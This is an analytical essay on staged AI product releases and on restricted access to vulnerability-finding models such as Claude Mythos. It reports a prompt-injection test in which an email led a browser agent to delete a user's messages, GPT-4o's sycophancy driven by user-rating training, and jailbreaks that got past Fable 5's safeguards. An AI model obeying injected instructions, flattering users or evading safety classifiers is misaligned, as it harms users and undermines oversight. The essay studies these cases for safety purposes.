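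Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the earlier tests had helped inform the new preview (*Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*, 2023). Both statements could be true if the team learned from what it measured but nobody read the forum. As with the Windows update that deleted files in 2018, testers reported a fault and Microsoft released the product to a much larger group without fixing it.

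A limited test can also expose people to a model before it has passed the firm's own safety review. Microsoft said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it and OpenAI had a joint board that reviewed powerful models before their first release. But a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. Microsoft said that the chatbot described in complaints from India used earlier models, so those complaints may not concern GPT-4.

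### Recall and its critics

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of a new kind of Windows computer. It takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and uses AI to let people search the pictures for something they saw earlier. The company planned to offer a preview to every buyer on 18 June. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, says Microsoft had kept Recall secret during development and had not run a public preview.

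Outside researchers examined an early version of Recall before that date. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024) quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, warning that an attacker could steal a person's whole history of computer use with a few lines of code. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) explains that Recall stored everything in an unencrypted database that other users of the same computer could read.

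On 7 June, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised more encryption. Six days later, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), it cancelled the broad preview and said members of the Windows Insider programme would get the feature first. By September, it had redesigned Recall so that the stored pictures stayed encrypted in an isolated part of the computer's memory until their owner signed in. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), an internal team spent months attacking the new design and an outside firm also tested it. Microsoft did not publish the results.

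Microsoft released Recall to some Windows Insiders on 22 November 2024 and to those with the remaining compatible computers two weeks later, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). It began a gradual release to other customers on 25 April 2025, which took about a month, according to its *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Outside criticism had delayed the product by ten months.

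Recall's most serious flaw came to light before the first planned stage began, so the staged release didn't uncover it. Ordinary testers would probably have missed it, because a database that a thief can read still works normally for its owner. Microsoft's early announcement helped by giving researchers four weeks to examine Recall before customers had it. The delay also cost Microsoft relatively little, because it could sell the computers without the feature.

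A journalist found a smaller fault during the Insider stage. SANS's *Microsoft's AI Recall Captures Sensitive Data Despite Safeguards* describes tests by Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware in which a filter meant to ignore card numbers and similar details worked inconsistently. After the wider release, The Register's *Tested* (2025) reported that Recall could still capture credit card numbers and passwords. Alexander Hagenah, a researcher who had exposed the original database's weakness, said in 2026 that other software running under the user's account could still extract data. Microsoft replied that this was consistent with the documented design and not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The rebuilt version is much safer than the first, but five months of testing with volunteers did not remove the filter's faults.

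### A browser agent under attack

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its AI model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email told the model to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and the model did so without asking for confirmation.

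*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of its browser agent against 29 kinds of attack, using 123 test cases. Without new defences, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. Anthropic then required the agent to ask permission before risky actions such as purchases, blocked some categories of website, and trained programs to recognise suspicious instructions. The success rate fell to 11.2%. On four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a page's code, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

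These are some of the clearest before-and-after figures in any AI launch, but they come from Anthropic's own simulated attacks and predate the pilot. A small first group was sensible because, if each attack has an independent 11.2% chance of success, a user whose agent encounters ten attacks has a 70% chance that at least one will succeed. Anthropic therefore admitted only 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan at first and advised them not to use the agent on financial, legal or medical sites.

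Anthropic hoped the pilot would reveal forms of attack that its testers had not imagined. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against a newer model with updated defences, which it said was still a meaningful risk. The later test used a stronger simulated attacker, so the two rates are not directly comparable. They also cannot be used to determine how much of the improvement came from pilot users, because Anthropic changed both the model and the defences between the tests.

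### A year of volunteers at Google

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The company tested an early version for a year with volunteers from its Search Labs programme, and said they had used the summaries billions of times. On 14 May 2024, it started showing the summaries to everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which Google suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks.

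Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the failures in a post on 30 May. The advice about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum, and the advice about rocks came from a satirical article that another website had republished. Reid said that before the launch Google had also tested the system with questions meant to make it fail and tried it on a share of live searches, but that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Some of the screenshots were fake, and some people were deliberately asking absurd questions.

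Google then made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and restrictions on summaries for some health searches. A year of testing should have produced changes like these. Reid said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. That may explain why the volunteers missed that error, but it doesn't explain the system's underlying failure to distinguish jokes from advice. There had also been some warning that the system repeated bad material. In August 2023, during the volunteer stage, Piltch reported in Tom's Hardware that Google's summaries listed supposed benefits of slavery.

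Google's own measurements are more reassuring, but they can miss harmful errors. The company found content policy violations in fewer than 1 in 7 million distinct searches that produced a summary, and said the summaries were about as accurate as an older feature that quotes a single website. Bad cooking advice may not violate any content policy, and a measure of average accuracy gives a wrong football score and a dangerous instruction equal weight. A large group of volunteers produces plenty of data, but someone still has to decide which errors to look for.

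### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On 2 May, the company published an unusually candid account of its decisions, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

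To review such an update, OpenAI normally runs offline evaluations, including tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety. Experienced staff also talk to the model to judge whether it seems helpful and appropriate, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, a small controlled experiment that compares users' behaviour and ratings under the old and new versions.

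The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly called the problem sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk before. The company had no evaluation that measured it.

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, despite some unease about it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

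The A/B test failed partly because it judged the update by users' approval, which the model had been trained partly to win. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. People reading documents in Microsoft Word were also worse off with a feature that testers had praised, but that experiment recorded what people did with their documents. OpenAI had no equally simple way to tell when a flattering answer had led someone to a bad decision.

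ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had released the update to only 1% of them for the same few days, about 5 million people would have used the faulty version. That would have spared most users, provided that the smaller group complained enough for OpenAI to withdraw it. A longer test that looked only at ratings might have confirmed that people enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI did not report how many people the update harmed, so nobody can calculate how much harm the rollback prevented.

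Experts gave a warning during the early stages, but they had no authority to stop the launch. OpenAI promised to change this by letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned evaluations for sycophancy and an optional "alpha" stage in which volunteers would comment before a launch. The power to block a release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because more comments would not have helped if good ratings could still outweigh them.

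### Invitations, queues and publicity

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 through an invitation-only app in the United States and Canada, and described the invitations as part of a cautious rollout. Living people were supposed to appear in videos only if they had recorded their face and voice and chosen who could use them. Users could not upload photographs of people to turn into videos.

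OpenAI's restrictions still allowed videos of historical figures, and users made insulting ones of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, after his estate objected, the company paused the creation of videos with his likeness. The app had also generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent during the invitation-only period. On 20 October, he and OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the company said it had strengthened its safeguards.

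The invitation stage gave OpenAI a chance to respond before opening the app more widely. But invitations did little to keep the group small, because new users received more invitations to pass on. People downloaded the app more than a million times in under five days. Users could also post their videos on other platforms, where people without an invitation could watch them. The harm to King's family and Cranston did not depend on their having accounts. They and their representatives, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, brought these problems to public attention.

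A waitlist can also be good advertising. Microsoft told people that they could move up Bing's waitlist by making its products the default on their computers and installing the Bing app, and said more than a million people had joined within 48 hours. Giving priority this way rewarded loyal customers, who are not necessarily the people most likely to find faults. While people waited for access to DALL·E 2, OpenAI showed off the images it produced on a dedicated Instagram account.

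A waitlist can serve both publicity and safety, since it lets a firm spread out demand and stop admissions if something goes wrong. Its value for safety depends on whether the firm adjusts the pace of admissions to what it learns. Jang said OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system, which is the right principle, but she did not say what result would have slowed admissions. Unless a firm states such a condition, outsiders can't tell whether a waitlist is a safety measure or only a queue for a popular product.

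### Grok, restricted after the abuse

The image editor in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no comparable early stage. In late December 2025, the social network X let users ask Grok to alter pictures that other people had posted. Many used it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same to children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not show how many were edits of real people's photographs.

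On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image feature on its site to paying subscribers. Payment makes users easier to identify. However, subscribers could still make the same images, and anyone could still use the Grok app for free. Britain's government objected that X had merely turned an abusive tool into a premium service. About five days later, X said it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

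A limited first stage would have made this abuse obvious within a day to a company willing to look. If 1% of users had received the editor and misused it at the estimated rate, they would have made about 2,700 sexualised images a day. But xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual material since August 2025, so it may have regarded some of this use as acceptable. The main difference from Sora 2 was probably the safeguards rather than the invitations, since OpenAI had at least blocked uploads of people's photographs.

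### Who chose the testers and who could stop

In every case that had an early stage, the firm chose the testers or set the rules for admitting them. OpenAI picked artists and academics for DALL·E 2, Anthropic picked subscribers to an expensive plan, and Google relied on volunteers. But the most useful criticism often came from people no firm had selected for the purpose, such as Beaumont, Piltch and the user in India. This supports the proposal to let a neutral third party choose some early users, especially people with the skill and motive to break the product.

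Every firm could stop or reverse its launch, and none needed an outsider's permission to go ahead. Microsoft delayed Recall after public criticism. OpenAI could have stopped the launch of GPT-4o but gave more weight to ratings than to its own experts. In the Indian test of GPT-4, Microsoft reportedly bypassed the one body that was supposed to give permission. The early stages reduced harm when a clear warning reached someone willing to delay or restrict the product, and no case suggests that more testers could have helped when a firm was unwilling to act.

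These eight launches are too few and too famous to give a success rate for staged release. As with software outages, many successes never become public, and evidence of failures can disappear too. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted the Indian user's complaint and later noted that Microsoft's forum had gone offline, leaving only an archived copy. Firms also choose which figures to publish. OpenAI reported DALL·E 2's violation rate when it was low and 400 people had access, but wrote its frank account of GPT-4o only after millions of people had seen the problem.

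| Product | Early access | What came to light, and who found it | What the firm changed | After wider release | What the firm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | About 400 chosen people, then a waitlist; 3½ months before the beta | Biased pictures; OpenAI knew, and users flagged more | Filters, limits on faces, more varied people | No updated violation rate in the launch posts | Confirmed violations, under 0.015% of downloaded or shared pictures |
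| Bing chat | Small tests in India, then a waitlist from February 2023 | Hostile replies; users in India, then preview testers | Five questions per session | Hostility reached the global preview despite the Indian complaint | 71% thumbs-up; length of chats |
| Recall | Windows Insiders for 5 months | Readable database; outside researchers, before the stage | Opt-in, encryption, isolation | Filter still missed card numbers and passwords | Security tests, results unpublished |
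| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers at first; 3 months before all Max users | Prompt injection; Anthropic's testers, before the pilot | Permissions, blocked sites, detection | About 1% of simulated attacks still worked | Attack success, 23.6% before defences and 11.2% after |
| AI Overviews | Volunteers for a year | Offensive summaries; a journalist | Over a dozen fixes, after launch | Advice to eat glue and rocks | Policy violations, accuracy |
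| Sora 2 | Invited users from 30 September 2025 | Unwanted likenesses; the people affected and their representatives | Pause on King, stronger safeguards | Main problems arose during the invitation stage | Filter performance on prepared tests |
| GPT-4o update | A small share of users; length undisclosed | Odd tone; expert testers | Nothing before launch, then a rollback | Flattery and encouragement of impulsive acts | Offline scores, user approval |
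| Grok image editing | No comparable stage | Sexualised images; users and campaigners | Paid access, then a block on such edits | Abuse began at once | No published harm measure before launch |

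## Restricted access to AI models that find software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that other organisations could use it to find and repair security flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good. A firm that previews a chatbot or an image generator, by contrast, wants to find faults in its own product. The Mythos restriction is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start, and it is unusually well documented because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find and the repairs that follow.

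### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Almost all large programs contain undiscovered security flaws. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take over a machine. Both steps used to require rare skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

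Earlier models could also find flaws, but they were much worse at exploiting them. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

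Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to stop customers from using these skills in attacks, so releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have helped attackers immediately. But it expected other developers to build similar models soon, and software makers would have been unprepared for them if Anthropic had kept its model private. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

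On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group mostly lacked.

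Security researchers call this approach differential access. The developer asks who might do harm with a model and also who could use it to protect the most people, and gives the latter access first. Software suppliers are attractive choices because one repair to widely used code protects everyone who runs it. But each organisation given access is another place where an attacker could steal a password and use the model, so the developer cannot simply admit everyone who would benefit.

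### A simple model of the head start

A flaw stops being useful to attackers once someone has found it, repaired it and installed the repair on the machines at risk. The share of the danger that a head start removes is therefore roughly:

share removed = F × R × I

F is the share of dangerous flaws that defenders find, R is the share of found flaws that someone repairs, and I is the share of affected machines that receive the repair. Each share includes only what happens before attackers gain a similar ability.

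If defenders find 60% of the flaws, repair 20% of those and install the repairs on half the machines, they remove 6% of the danger. Raising the share of flaws they find by 30 points, to 90%, would increase that to 9%. Raising the share they repair by the same amount, to 50%, would increase it to 15% instead. A better model for finding flaws therefore helps little if nobody has time to repair them.

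Defenders would also have made some repairs without the restricted model. If they would have removed 2% of the danger by the same date using models already on sale, the head start accounts for only 4 of the 6 percentage points. As Commey argued, some attackers get a comparable model much sooner than others.

A patch can help attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines that still run the old one. Partly for this reason, software companies usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

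### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Besides giving the model to partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many of the maintainers who look after such projects are volunteers. Anthropic reported its early results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The table's first figure for May comes from that update, and the other two counts come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

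| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The November count covers all the Claude models Anthropic uses for this work, including some that were never restricted, so it overstates what Mythos Preview achieved.

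Most candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic says it has yet to report many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

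Between late May and early November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers had released patches without announcing them, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason was fair at the time but cannot explain the November figures, because by then every flaw reported in May was more than 150 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. Some of the rest may be false alarms or bugs too minor to fix, and Anthropic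 may have missed some unannounced patches.

Overload is the more convincing explanation. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written security reports went from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on these reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

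Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. Of the 530 that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity in May, they had patched 75, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the others. The head start has therefore removed more danger than the number of patches suggests. However, Anthropic expected reviewers to confirm nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity once they had checked all its scan results, and the 75 patched are about 2% of that number.

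The dashboard has no figure for installation, the last step, and Anthropic warns that people may not have widely installed a patch that exists. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Each device stays exposed until someone updates it, and many household devices may never get an update.

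### Why some organisations repaired flaws faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, although Mozilla may also have looked harder the second time. Mozilla controls its own code and normally updates people's browsers automatically, so it can find a flaw and install the fix within weeks.

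Companies that run their own servers have a similar advantage, because they can install repairs without waiting for customers. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. After the first month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. This private work may be the most valuable part of Project Glasswing, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not report the total number of those flaws that the partners had repaired.

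Businesses also repaired flaws quickly with a publicly available model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over 20 times the number of open-source patches in the May count. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own code without persuading a volunteer to do it.

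This result complicates the case for Project Glasswing, because if customers can repair thousands of flaws with a model that anyone can buy, the partners could have done part of their work without Mythos Preview. The restricted model's contribution is the flaws it found that weaker models would have missed, and nobody has published a count of those. Running a weaker model on the same code with the same budget would provide one.

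### Disputes over the figures

About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Patrick Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and attacks.

His strongest objection is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. In Anthropic's own review in May, human reviewers confirmed the rating for only 62% of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The partners' total of more than 10,000 may need a similar reduction if it also relies on the model's ratings.

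Garrity also found that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Separate lists of public advisories did not match the ledger either. Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure window closes, which could explain some of the gap, but Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little.

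He was less persuasive about false alarms. He doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, close to the error rate that Anthropic's claim implies. The share could still rise, because maintainers had not settled most of the cases. Stenberg had a much worse result with curl, where he confirmed one of the five flaws that Mythos reported. Five reports on one heavily examined program are too few to give a general rate, though they show how much a maintainer's opinion can differ from a security firm's.

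Part of that difference arises because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic, so the head start did not contribute to those repairs. Anthropic now describes its accuracy figure as only one indication of the project's impact, and the number of patches as a more reliable one.

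In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found something "fishy" in the data. He objected that Anthropic expected people to trust results it would not release, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The restriction attracted publicity, but that doesn't show it was unjustified. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That test measured the ability to carry out attacks, whereas Schneier's claim was about finding flaws, so both could be right. Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to create excitement, but that the caution was justified in this case. He checked one of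 Anthropic's examples and found that on 25 March, 13 days before the announcement, OpenBSD had published a patch for code that was about 27 years old.

Anthropic says it keeps details secret because publishing them early would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding in the ledger, a short code calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company did not invent or change the finding after publishing the hash. The hash does not show that an undisclosed flaw is serious. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates are a poor guide to when things happened.

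### Whether attacks rose or fell

Anthropic's dashboard and Garrity's review count flaws, reports and patches, not attacks, so none of these figures measures harm. Anthropic describes one case in which the model directly helped to stop a crime. Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and block a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

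The total number of attacks in 2026 would not show whether the defenders' head start reduced harm, even if someone had counted them accurately. Publicly available models improved during the same months, which helped both attackers and defenders. Software makers also released more patches, and each patch gave attackers a clue about flaws in the previous version. Attacks could have risen even if the head start prevented many others, or fallen for unrelated reasons.

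A more informative study would follow individual flaws. By November, CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, had 230 entries from Anthropic's findings. Researchers could count how many of these flaws attackers exploited before and after they were patched, then compare the results with those for equally serious flaws in similar software that people had found by other means. The comparison would still miss attacks that never happened because a flaw was gone before any attacker looked for it.

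### A public version with safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released one a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the release followed that statement. Anthropic had spent months on the work, so it was presumably almost complete by 2 June.

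On 9 June, Anthropic released one model as two products. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and replies. When they flag a request about cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity classifiers, went only to the Glasswing partners.

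These safeguards are the clearest change the delay produced. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of dangerous requests, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic concluded that such a technique probably cannot be ruled out, and aimed to make it so slow and expensive that the company would notice an attacker before much harm occurred.

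The partners, chosen for defensive work, probably contributed little to this improvement. The restriction helped because it gave Anthropic two months to build the safeguards and try to break them while the public had no access.

### How the US government came to control access

The US government began taking part in these decisions in June. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", according to ABC News. Sacks thought the warning had frightened officials, though he accepted there was some truth in it.

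Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for AI models. Trump had rejected a broader draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

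The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for flaws and decide which patches were most urgent. This would help maintainers who receive the same report from several AI companies, but coordination does not by itself give them more time to write patches.

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power instead. The table shows how access changed from then on.

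| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5; about 20 customers get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol opens to the public |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its scheme for vetted security workers to three levels of access |
| November | Mythos 5.2 becomes available to vetted organisations |

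### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had not explained its concern in detail in its letter.

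Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its partners. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

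If that is right, the suspension prevented almost no harm from the method in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He said the research revealed no risk that other public models did not already pose, and that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. Other security experts also criticised the order. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, but Anthropic found no sign of this.

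The suspension led to one change in the safeguards, a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

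Anthropic could probably have added the classifier without switching the models off. It could also have left Mythos 5 with the Glasswing partners, because Amazon's method bypassed safeguards that Mythos 5 did not have. The government's order took the stronger tool away from defenders because of a weakness in the public version. Defenders could still use the older Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two new models.

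The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even from hundreds of millions of people, but that doing so can be a mistake if nobody first checks what the same users could do with other models.

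Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Based on the evidence Anthropic and Stamos described, Amazon's method would have scored very low on added ability. A shared scale would give governments a reason to leave a model running despite a minor weakness and a clearer basis for stopping it over a serious one.

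### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the next model to face restrictions. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the model's first users. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The executive order had described a voluntary arrangement in which developers and officials chose partners together, but in practice the government could veto each customer.

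The preview began on 26 June and lasted 13 days. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process standard, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, so the officials had reason for concern. However, in OpenAI's tests on two browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

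CAISI evaluated Sol during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said that officials had raised concerns for the company to resolve, but he did not say what the concerns were. The review may have led to real improvements, but outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers found a dangerous weakness or only asked for clearer documents.

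OpenAI had done much of its safety work by the time it announced the preview, including more than 700,000 hours of computing time spent on automated attempts to break its safeguards. IT Brief UK gives about the same total for the period before the general release, which suggests that the 13-day preview added little of this kind of testing. The 20 cooperative customers could show whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work, but they were unlikely to show how well the safeguards stopped a determined criminal.

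The Department of Commerce approved a wider release after further tests, and OpenAI began to admit preview customers in other countries shortly before that release, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. When the public got access on 9 July, OpenAI announced stricter rules for its most specialised security models, whose users need a physical security key or similar device to sign in. This is a sensible protection when a developer limits a dangerous ability to people it trusts, because it makes a stolen password less useful.

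### From a temporary restriction to a permanent one

When Fable 5 returned in July, Mythos 5 stayed restricted to a small set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign power company or hospital supplier that had joined Project Glasswing in June could therefore lose access to the newest model because of a US government decision, even if it had done nothing wrong.

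On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security workers apply for models with fewer safeguards. The programme now has three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners are moving into one of them. Organisations now apply instead of being invited, which should extend access to smaller ones that Anthropic would not have thought to invite.

Mythos 5.2 was the latest restricted model as of late November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic offers it to vetted security and biology organisations. The company first restricted Mythos Preview because the model lacked safeguards. It now releases each model to everyone with safeguards, and to vetted users without some of them. Most of a model's abilities now reach the public with little delay, but the most dangerous ones stay restricted indefinitely.

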